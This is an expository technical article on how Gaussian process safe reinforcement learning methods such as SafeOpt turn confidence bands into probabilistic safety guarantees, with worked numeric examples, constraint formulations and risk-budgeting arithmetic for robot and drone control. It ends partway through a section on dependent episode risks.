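# Probabilistic safety guarantees in Gaussian process reinforcement learning, and how constraints are still violated

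## Gaussian processes, learning by trial, and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of a system (such as a drone's position and speed), chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. It chooses actions using a rule, the policy, that maps states to actions. The agent learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward over a run, or episode. It isn't told which action would have been best, so it has to find out by trying. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect, often while it is still learning. Some safe methods use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with every prediction. The safety guarantees of these methods hold with high probability, and only under assumptions about the unknown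 system and the measurement noise.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is harmless in a video game but can wreck a physical machine. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, gave this as the main reason why reinforcement learning had hardly left academia, because the algorithms guarantee a good policy only in the long run and the policies they execute before then may be dangerous. A self-driving car that explored by random actions would almost certainly crash. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) ran learned policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they still name the lack of formal guarantees as a major obstacle in safety-critical uses.

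The agent has to act before it knows the consequences, because it learns them by acting. The only way to judge an untried action beforehand is to infer something about it from similar actions that turned out well. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes a physician choosing among many therapies, some new and some possibly painful, who starts near those known to be safe and works outward. Doing this by calculation requires a prediction for the untried case and a measure of how wrong the prediction might be.

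### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. More exactly, it is a collection of random variables, one for each input x, such that any finite number of them have a joint normal distribution. A GP is defined by a mean function, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The standard textbook is Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*.

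The kernel carries nearly all the assumptions. A very common choice in this literature is the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of the function before any data arrive, and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance between inputs over which the correlation between function values fades. The shorter the length-scale, the more rapidly the function can vary. With several inputs, each can have its own length-scale. Practitioners seldom know these numbers beforehand. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) sets them to the values that make the observed data most probable, a procedure called evidence maximization, and many later methods do the same.

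Now suppose that n measurements come in, at inputs x₁ to xₙ, and that each equals the true function value plus independent normal noise with variance σₙ². Conditioning the GP on them gives another GP, the posterior, with mean and variance

μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ kₓ

where y is the vector of measurements, K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, kₓ is the vector of kernel values between those inputs and x, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, and those taken close to x (as the kernel judges closeness) generally count for most. The variance starts at its prior value, k(x, x), and each measurement can only reduce it.

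The measured values y do not appear in the second formula. With the kernel and the noise variance fixed, σ²(x) depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values, so a surprising reading reduces the uncertainty as much as an expected one at the same point.

As a small example, let x be a single controller setting and f(x) the safety value of running the system with it. The setting is safe if f(x) is at least 0. The kernel has variance 1 and length-scale 1, and the only measurement is y = 1 at x = 0, with noise variance 0.01. The matrix K + σₙ² I is then the number 1.01, so the formulas simplify to μ(x) = k(x, 0) / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01. At x = 0.5 the kernel value is exp(−0.125) = 0.882, so the mean is 0.874, the variance 0.229 and the standard deviation 0.478.

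| x | k(x, 0) | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.601 | 0.797 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.000 |

By x = 3 the measurement has no practical effect and the GP is back at its prior. All the means in the table are above the safety threshold of 0, so a method that used only the mean would classify every one of these settings as safe. The standard deviation distinguishes them, because the mean is 1.83 standard deviations above the threshold at x = 0.5 but only 0.75 at x = 1. The margin required depends on the band multiplier β, the number of standard deviations that a method subtracts from the mean before comparing the result with the threshold.

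Ordinary exploration uses the same two numbers in the opposite way. GP-UCB, a well-known algorithm for maximizing an unknown function, goes where the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation is largest, because the function might be very good there. If the safety value is also the quantity to be maximized, GP-UCB with a multiple of 2 would pick its second trial near x = 1.3 (or −1.3). The mean there is about 0.43 and the standard deviation about 0.90, so under the GP the true value has roughly a three in ten chance of lying below the threshold. Sui and colleagues point out that such algorithms accept low immediate rewards in order to explore, even though a low reward may mean an injured patient.

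The example also shows how strongly the predicted uncertainty depends on the kernel. A length-scale of 2 lowers the standard deviation at x = 0.5 from 0.478 to 0.264, while a length-scale of 0.5 raises it to 0.797. One measurement is not enough to choose between the three length-scales, because it is equally probable under all of them.

### Ignorance and randomness

In GP regression, the posterior variance σ²(x) represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and the noise variance σₙ² represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. No further information will settle whether a tossed coin will land heads. A person may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. *Statistical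 Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the variance of a new measurement at x as the sum σ²(x) + σₙ². In the example, this is 0.229 + 0.01 = 0.239 at x = 0.5.

More data reduce the first kind if they come from the right place. A second reading at x = 0 reduces the standard deviation there from 0.100 to 0.071, and further readings push it toward zero. But no number of readings at x = 0 will bring the standard deviation at x = 0.5 below 0.470. To learn about x = 0.5, the agent has to go nearer to it, which may not be safe.

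The separation is not quite clean. *Wiener Chaos in Kernel Regression* (2023) points out that the "epistemic" variance still contains σₙ², because the GP learns from noisy data; with a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the standard deviation at x = 0.5 would be 0.781. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious reservation. The spread of a model's posterior matches the real state of ignorance only if the calculation is exact and the data were generated by the prior and noise that the model assumes. Otherwise the predictions can have errors that the spread does not reflect. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on partly synthetic data where the right answer was known, and found that most tracked posterior variance more closely than the true expected error. A small σ(x) therefore means that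 little doubt remains if the kernel and the noise model are right, but it is not evidence that they are right.

### Two things to model

Safe learning methods use the GP in one of two ways. In safe Bayesian optimization, the input is a setting of the policy's parameters and the output is a safety value for an entire run with that setting, as in the example above. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, this way. They write each constraint as g(a) ≥ 0, where a is the parameter setting. To keep a robot clear of an obstacle, for example, g(a) can be based on the smallest distance to it along the path. Each experiment gives one measurement of each constraint, and the GP does not model the individual steps of the run.

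In model-based reinforcement learning, the GP models the system's dynamics. Its input is the current state and action, its output is the change in state by the next time step, and every time step of every run supplies a data point. The GP does not predict whether a state is acceptable, so the method must also chain one-step predictions into a trajectory, or otherwise determine where the dynamics lead, and compare the result with the limits.

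Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) observe in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* that modelling the parameters generally requires a simple controller with very few parameters, but can in principle handle complicated dynamics because it doesn't have to model them. Berkenkamp and colleagues, in their 2017 work on dynamics, add that parameter tuning finds policies specific to one task and requires the system to be reset between trials. A dynamics model can be reused from one policy to the next. The noise can also differ, since in parameter tuning it is error in the measured safety value and doesn't affect the true value, while in the dynamics model of Deisenroth and colleagues it is a disturbance that changes the system's state.

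Deisenroth and colleagues first published PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control) in 2011 and described it in full in 2015. It used a GP dynamics model to learn control tasks on real hardware from very few trials. It had no safety constraint, and it started with random control signals and then minimized expected cost. In 2015 Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which models the function to be optimized and samples only where the model places its value above a threshold with high probability. They tested it on synthetic functions, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord. The quadrotor work extended SafeOpt to several constraints separate from performance. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the high-probability guarantee to systems with learned dynamics. They used a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that must fall at every step, to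 certify a region from which the system always returns to its target state, and they enlarged that region as data came in. In simulation, their algorithm improved a neural network policy for balancing an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

### What a constraint can require

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and a guarantee for one may imply little about another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify seven common formulations. These and the per-step probability limits described in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fall into four broad kinds. In the table, c is the cost the agent incurs for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight, and ξ is a budget.

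| Constraint on | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ |
| Probability per step | P(sₜ is unsafe) ≤ εₜ, for every t |
| Probability over a trajectory | P(sₜ is unsafe for at least one t) ≤ ε |
| Every step, absolutely | P(sₜ is unsafe) = 0, for every t |

A limit on expected cost is among the most popular constraints, largely because expected cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so standard algorithms can handle it. It is also the weakest constraint where single failures matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both from accumulating. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right in every episode. If only the expected damage must not exceed 5, the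 best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its expected damage is exactly 5, but about a third of its episodes do more than 5 units of damage, and one in 38 does 20 or more. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, calls methods that guarantee safety only in expectation unsuitable for highly safety-critical domains. This seems right for harm that safer episodes cannot offset.

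Per-step and trajectory constraints both limit a probability, but a limit of 0.001 per step allows the probability of at least one violation in 200 steps to reach 0.2. A trajectory constraint limits this larger probability directly. Polymenakos and colleagues compute that probability from their GP before they let a policy run. Trajectory constraints are harder to work with, so some methods instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Keeping the expected number within the trajectory limit therefore guarantees the trajectory constraint, but it also rules out some policies that satisfy that constraint. For example, a policy that leaves the safe region in 1% of runs and then stays outside for 100 steps satisfies a trajectory limit of 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1. Mestres and colleagues make the more general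 point that a suitably chosen cost constraint can imply the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

A GP alone cannot guarantee that an absolute constraint will hold. A normal distribution gives some probability to every value, however extreme, so finite noisy data never bring the probability of a violation to zero. Goodall notes that hard guarantees depend on strong prior knowledge, such as the exact dynamics. Wachi and colleagues connect SafeOpt with the absolute formulation, and its requirement does have that form, since every sampled value must lie above the threshold. But the theorem guarantees this only with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure over the whole run. That uncertainty is about the fixed function being learned, not randomness in how the system behaves.

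### Starting from somewhere safe

The agent still needs a safe first action. Before any data arrive, a GP with zero mean gives every input the same prediction and uncertainty, and no input clears the safety threshold. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without further assumptions, so they start from a seed set of one or more decisions already known to be safe. Nearly all later methods do something similar. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) keeps the seed set unchanged in its revisions of SafeOpt. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues note that simulation or domain knowledge often provides parameters that are safe but perform poorly. The 2017 method starts from a policy that stabilizes the system in a small region around the target but is explicitly unsafe elsewhere. Goodall assumes more, requiring both a backup policy, which is a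 simple trusted controller that takes over when the learned policy's action cannot be certified, and a region that this controller never leaves.

The starting point also limits what the agent can find. SafeOpt expands outward from its seeds, so it may never reach a better setting that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones. Its theorem guarantees a near-optimal value only among the settings that can be reached safely, and that value can be well short of the best overall.

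Some methods outside the GP literature can start from an unsafe policy. The method of Mestres and colleagues is one, but it guarantees only that the violation shrinks toward a small bound during training, and its early runs are unsafe.

Some methods assume that their starting point is safe, based on an engineer's judgment, a simulator or an earlier trial, and the algorithm does not check this. SafeOpt sets the lower bound of every seed to the safety threshold before the first measurement. Later measurements can raise that bound but never lower it, so if a seed is actually unsafe, the algorithm may violate the constraint on its first trial even if the GP has no error.

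## How a confidence band becomes a safety certificate

A confidence band extends β standard deviations above and below the GP's mean. At x = 0.5 in the running example, the lower end is 0.16 when β = 1.5, which is above the safety threshold of 0, so the setting passes. When β = 2, the lower end is −0.08 and the setting fails. GP regression supplies the mean and standard deviation but not β, so the guarantee depends on the choice of β.

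A β taken from a table of the normal distribution gives a probability for only one input, checked once. For example, under the GP, the true value at x = 0.5 lies below μ − 2σ with probability 2.3%. A safe learning method compares many candidate settings with the threshold and repeats the comparisons after every trial, so a large error has many chances to occur. The method also runs only settings with a high lower bound, which favours settings whose values the GP happens to overestimate.

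The 2.3% is also a Bayesian probability. It treats the function itself as random, drawn from the GP prior and then narrowed down by the data. A real machine has one safety function, which is fixed and unknown. The frequentist reading keeps that function fixed and imagines repeating the whole experiment with fresh noise. Fiedler and colleagues, in their 2024 study of SafeOpt, argue that safe optimization needs a band of this second kind, valid at all inputs and at all times:

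P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for every input x and every round t ) ≥ 1 − δ

### A band for one fixed function

No finite set of measurements can support such a band for every function, because a function could drop below the threshold between two measurements, however close they are. Most guarantees exclude such functions by limiting a function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). For a kernel k, this space contains all weighted sums Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j.

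The norm limits how much a function can change between two inputs. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, note that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

With the running example's kernel, the square root is 0.485 for the inputs 0 and 0.5. A function with norm 1 can therefore change by at most 0.485 between them, and a function that falls from 1 to 0 over that distance must have a norm above 2.

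Suppose that the norm of f is at most B, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning that its extremes are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Then the band holds at all inputs and in all rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( √det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

Here λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes (σₙ² in the earlier formulas), and K is the kernel matrix, as before. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) derive the underlying inequality in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* and credit it to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which they say researchers had largely overlooked. Every quantity in the formula is either a stated assumption or can be computed from the inputs measured so far.

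For the running example, let B = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. With only one measurement, the determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, so β = 1 + √(2 ln(10.05/0.01)) = 4.72. The lower end of the band at x = 0.5 is then −1.38. Fiedler and colleagues print the formula without the square root on the determinant, although they use it in their next line of algebra. Omitting it keeps the bound valid but makes it looser than necessary, raising β to 5.29 and lowering the bound to −1.66.

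B matters even when the measurements are perfect, because it limits what the function can do where nobody has measured it. R describes the real noise, while λ is a setting of the model, and the two need not match. Here λ = R², so the factor R/√λ is 1. The determinant grows with the amount of information in the measurements, so a second reading at x = 0 would raise β only to 4.81, while one far away would raise it to 5.29. β depends only weakly on δ. Lowering the allowed failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β from 4.72 to 5.80.

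The proof splits the error of the posterior mean into two parts. The first is the error that a weighted sum of measurements would have in estimating f(x) even without noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that this error is at most Bσ(x), which is 0.478 at x = 0.5 in the example. This bound gives the first term of β.

The noise adds an error of at most σ(x)/√λ times a single number, Zₜ, which combines all the noise so far, weighted according to where each measurement was. The input x affects this product only through σ(x), so one limit on Zₜ covers every input at once. To cover every round as well, Whitehouse and colleagues study the quantity

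Mₜ = exp(Zₜ² / 2R²) / √det(I + Kₜ/λ)

Mₜ is a non-negative supermartingale: it starts at 1, is never negative, and its expected value after the next measurement is never higher than its present value. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler who never gets a favourable bet. By Ville's inequality, the probability that Mₜ ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, just as a gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100. As long as Mₜ stays below 1/δ, Zₜ is less than R√(2 ln(√det(I + Kₜ/λ)/δ)), and dividing this bound by √λ gives the second term of β.

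This argument holds even when the agent chooses each input after seeing all earlier results, as a learning agent must. It requires only that the new noise be sub-Gaussian given everything that came before. It assumes no probability distribution over the function. Berkenkamp and colleagues note in their quadrotor work that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound. Chowdhury and Gopalan likewise describe the GP prior as only an aid to designing the algorithm.

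### Other routes to a band

Much of the literature uses an earlier form of the bound, Theorem 2 of Chowdhury and Gopalan:

β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

The quantity γ is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ln √det(I + K/λ) that any choice of the same number of inputs could produce. This formula uses γ where the computable formula uses the information the agent actually gathered. Because γ is known before the run begins, it is convenient for proving how fast an algorithm learns. It is less convenient for running one, since γ is hard to calculate exactly and can grow fast when there are many input dimensions.

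The theorem also sets λ to 1 + 2/T, where T is the number of rounds. For 100 rounds λ is 1.02, and the GP gives each measurement much less weight. In the example, the mean at x = 0.5 drops to 0.437 and the standard deviation rises to 0.784. The lower bound is therefore −0.62, even though the multiplier is only 1.34. Values of β are comparable only when λ is the same.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, observe that the guarantee still holds when λ differs from the real noise variance, and that the best choice of λ is unclear. In the example, λ = 0.15 is close to the best for x = 0.5. It gives β = 1.87 and a lower bound of −0.29, which is much better than −1.38 but still does not certify safety.

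The Bayesian route does not need B. It assumes instead that f is a random draw from the GP and that the noise is normal. At one input, the probability that f is more than c standard deviations from the mean is then at most exp(−c²/2). For a finite list of candidates, one can add these probabilities over all candidates and rounds and choose c so that the total is at most δ. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses a band of this type for a reward function and a safety function together. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.01, its multiplier c is 4.6 in the first round and 6.3 in the hundredth.

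A continuous range of inputs has infinitely many points, so the sum would diverge. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, solve this with a grid. They add up the probabilities over the M grid points, and then limit how much the function, the mean and the standard deviation can change within a distance τ, the grid constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every input is at most

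√(2 ln(M/δ)) · σ(x) + (L_μ + L_f)τ + √(2 ln(M/δ)) · ω(τ)

L_μ and L_f are Lipschitz constants, upper limits on how fast the mean and the true function can change, and ω(τ) limits the change in the standard deviation. A smaller τ gives a finer grid with more points, but the band depends on the number of points, M, only through a logarithm, so the extra points widen it only slightly. If an engineer cannot supply L_f, the GP yields a value that holds with high probability. The theorem covers one data set, so a method that updates its data every round has to divide δ among the rounds.

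The table compares the bands at x = 0.5, with B = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 where they apply. The grid bound uses inputs from −3 to 3, τ = 0.001 and L_f = 2.

| Band | λ | β | Lower bound at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Fixed multiplier | 0.01 | 2 | −0.08 |
| Computable bound | 0.01 | 4.72 | −1.38 |
| Computable bound | 0.15 | 1.87 | −0.29 |
| Information-gain bound, 100 rounds | 1.02 | 1.34 | −0.62 |
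| Bayesian grid bound | 0.01 | 5.16, plus 0.26 | −1.85 |

Lederer and colleagues object to norm bounds because B is very hard to determine and because the RKHS is a small space. For the squared exponential kernel it contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, while the GP prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Fiedler and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, reply that robust control needs a worst-case guarantee for the particular system being controlled, which a Bayesian bound does not give. Both objections seem sound, because physical knowledge rarely translates into a value of B, and a prior is hard to justify for a single robot unless it describes a population of similar robots from which that robot came.

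The computable band is wide partly because it has to hold for every round and every way of choosing the inputs. The 2021 paper also gives a narrower band for a single data set whose inputs are chosen in advance. With the same B, R, λ and δ, the narrower band's lower bound at x = 0.5 is 0.06, which is enough for a certificate. The computable bound of −1.38 is weaker than the bound known without any data, because with this kernel a norm of at most 1 already implies that f is never below −1.

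*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band for noise that never exceeds a known limit, and the band holds with certainty instead of with high probability. For large data sets, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the full GP with an approximation that requires less computation, then widens the band by a limit on the approximation error. The band still depends on the norm bound B. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) models a system's dynamics instead of a safety value, and it also assumes a known norm bound for each component.

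### From band to decision: SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm uses a confidence band to choose which settings to run. It works on a finite list of candidates and requires a safety threshold h, a seed set and a Lipschitz constant L for the function f. In the basic form, f measures both performance and safety. Each round has five steps.

1. Compute the band at every candidate and keep only the part that lies inside all earlier bands. Call its lower end ℓ(x) and its upper end u(x). From round to round, ℓ(x) can only rise and u(x) can only fall.
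2. Update the safe set. A candidate x′ is in it if some x from the previous safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. Find the possible maximizers, the safe settings whose u(x) is at least as high as the highest ℓ in the safe set. No other safe setting can be the best one.
4. Find the possible expanders, the safe settings x with u(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. If the true value at x turned out to be as high as u(x), learning it would allow the algorithm to certify x′.
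5. Among the maximizers and expanders, run the setting with the widest band, then add the noisy result to the data.

Suppose the candidates in the running example are 0.1 apart and x = 0 is the only seed. A norm of at most 1 implies L = 1 for this kernel. With β = 4.72, the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.990 − 4.72 × 0.0995 = 0.52. SafeOpt therefore certifies every setting within 0.52 of zero, including x = 0.5, even though the band at x = 0.5 extends down to −1.38. All eleven certified settings are still possible maximizers and expanders. The band is widest at the edges of the certified set, so the next trial is at 0.5 or −0.5. If the engineer knew only that L is at most 2, the safe set would end at ±0.2.

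To see why every trial is safe, assume that the band contains f everywhere and in every round. The seeds are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every setting in the safe set has been safe so far, and that a new setting x′ enters. Then some x in the previous safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h. The true value f(x) is at least ℓ(x), because the band holds. Between x and x′ the function can drop by at most L|x − x′|, so

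f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h

and x′ is safe too. The same reasoning applies in the next round, and so on to the end of the run. SafeOpt runs only settings from the safe set, so it never runs an unsafe one. The only random event in this argument is whether the band holds. That event has probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run, so the risk does not add up from trial to trial.

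Berkenkamp and colleagues left out L when they tuned their quadrotor. They argue that a suitable L is hard to specify, that a wrong one makes the algorithm too cautious or unsafe, and that the kernel already describes how smooth the function is. Their version certifies a setting if the lower bound at that setting is above the threshold for every constraint. The safety proof becomes even shorter, since f(x) ≥ ℓ(x) ≥ h, but they no longer prove that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach. Amani and colleagues certify settings the same way. Without L, the setting x = 0.5 can be certified only by its own lower bound, which is too low when β = 4.72.

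### The pull toward small constants

The multiplier in the original SafeOpt paper was far larger. Sui and colleagues set it to √(2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)), where t is the round and B limits the squared norm. In the running example, this is about 260 in the first round. At x = 0, where the standard deviation is 0.0995, the band would extend about 26 units below the mean, so the measurement would certify nothing beyond the seed. The number of trials their theorem needs to guarantee a near-optimal setting also grows with the square of the multiplier. They acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

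Engineers have therefore tended to pick β by hand. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that fix it at 2, 3 or 4, and to their knowledge every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants before theirs used a heuristic like this. The quadrotor experiments used β = 2, and the drone never ran an unsafe setting in a first test with 30 evaluations. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant multiplier roughly limits the probability of failure per iteration, not over all iterations.

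A run without accidents is encouraging, but it does not restore the theorem's guarantee. B, R and δ each have a meaning that an engineer can argue about, but Fiedler and colleagues see no principled way to derive a constant such as 2 for β from properties of the real system. Engineers also cannot safely tune β by trial and error on the machine, because an accident may be the first sign that the value is too small.

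A published formula can also give a β that is too small. The main theorem of the 2021 paper omits the factor 1/√λ, which is needed when λ is below 1. The 2024 paper includes it. In the running example, the formula without the factor gives β = 1.31 and a lower bound of 0.24, so x = 0.5 would pass. But the resulting band is too narrow even at x = 0, where the measurement was taken. If f(x) = k(x, 0), which has norm 1, and the noise is normal, the band misses f(0) about one time in five, although δ is 0.01.

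With a valid multiplier, SafeOpt guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that no trial in the whole run is unsafe, provided that the norm of f under the chosen kernel is at most B, the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, L is a true Lipschitz constant and every seed is safe. This probability refers only to the noise and does not include the chance that B or the kernel is wrong. If either is wrong, the theorem gives no probability of safety.

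## What a small allowed failure probability permits

Even if every assumption behind the guarantee holds, a violation can happen in two ways. Noise in the data may put the confidence band in the wrong place, which the guarantee allows with probability up to δ. Or the band may be right, but a chance disturbance, such as a gust of wind, pushes the system out of the safe region, which the guarantee allows with probability up to ε.

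SafeOpt needs only δ, because in parameter tuning the noise affects only the measurements. A method that models dynamics usually needs both δ and ε. Under Goodall's main theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the policy keeps the whole trajectory safe with probability at least 1 − ε. If the confidence band is wrong, which is the risk δ covers, it stays wrong for as long as the method relies on it. The risk covered by ε recurs in every episode, because each episode brings new disturbances.

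### Adding up the risks

The union bound, or Boole's inequality, states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. For a single episode, the probability of a violation is therefore at most δ + ε, which is 0.03 when δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02.

By the same rule, a risk of 0.0001 per step allows a risk of up to 0.1 over an episode of 1,000 steps, or 0.095 if the steps are independent. Goodall's published bounds follow this arithmetic. They guarantee safety with probability 0.98 for a 200-step balancing task and 0.90 for a 1,000-step hopping robot task.

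A modest ε adds up to a large risk over many episodes. If each episode independently has a 0.02 risk of violation, the chance of at least one violation in 50 episodes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. δ counts only once if all 50 episodes use the same band, but it counts again for each new learning run with new data, so δ = 0.01 allows the band to fail in about 10 of 1,000 separate runs. Not all of these failures would lead to a violation, because the band may be wrong only where the agent never goes, or may be too low, which is harmless.

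Designers also use the union bound in reverse, starting from a total risk and dividing it up. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the total risk as a resource to allocate. Equal shares are simplest, but a drone that crosses an open field and then a narrow gap does better to allocate most of the risk to the gap. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still relies on the union bound. For learning with GPs, *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2018) divides δ equally among the N planned trajectories. With δ = 0.05 and 100 trajectories, each may be unsafe with probability up to 0.0005.

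*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) builds one confidence set for the parameters of the dynamics model and plans trajectories that are safe for every parameter value in the set, so it does not need to split δ among constraints and time steps. SafeOpt's single confidence band has the same advantage.

The union bound is often loose because it counts overlapping events separately. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) points out that this double counting gets worse as the time steps get shorter. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of drifting into an obstacle and staying in contact for one second. At 10 steps per second, the step risks add up to 10%. At 100 steps per second they add up to 100%, so the bound is useless, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

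Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, measured the effect of this looseness on a simulated vehicle with known dynamics. When they required a 60% chance of a safe trajectory, the union-bound method found a policy with a cost of 5,822, compared with 4,122 for a method that tracked the trajectory probability exactly. The gap closes as the required chance approaches 100%, provided the system can be made that safe, so the union bound is least wasteful in applications that tolerate very little risk.

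### A budget for an unlimited run

If the allowed risk is the same at every step, the sum eventually exceeds any limit. To cover a run with no fixed end, a method can reduce the allowed risk at each step so that the infinite sum stays finite. Goodall suggests ε/(π²(t + 1)²) at step t, counting from zero. These terms add up to ε/6, so the schedule could allow six times as much risk at every step and still stay within ε.

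The safety margin must grow as the allowed failure probability shrinks. If the predicted state is normally distributed, its mean must be z standard deviations from a limit, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the allowed probability. The table uses the full schedule with ε = 0.1 and a single limit.

| Step | Allowed risk | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
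| 1 | 0.061 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.00061 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.0000061 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000061 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000000061 | 7.4 |

Splitting the allowed failure probability equally over 1,000 steps would need a margin of 3.7 standard deviations at every step, so the shrinking schedule is more cautious from step 25 onward. The method then rejects more of the learned policy's actions and uses the backup policy more often, only because the system has been running for longer. The margins grow slowly only because a normal distribution has thin tails. By step 1,000,000, the calculation depends on the shape of that distribution at probabilities too small to check against any data set.

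Some systems cannot keep to such a schedule. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, describe a state that must stay between −1 and 1 while a standard normal disturbance is added at every step. Even the best possible controller, which aims for 0 each time, fails with a probability of about 32% per step and about 98% within ten steps. More generally, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system with unbounded disturbances will eventually leave any bounded set, because sooner or later one disturbance will be large enough to push it out in a single step. Goodall avoids this by assuming that the disturbances have a known limit, which the backup policy can withstand.

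### One wrong band, many violations

The 64% figure depends on the episodes being independent. Without that assumption, if each of 50 episodes has a 0.02 risk of failure, the probability of at least one failure can be anywhere from 2%, if the episodes all fail together, to 100%, if exactly one of them always fails. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) makes the same point about time steps, that treating them as independent can overstate or understate the probability of failure.

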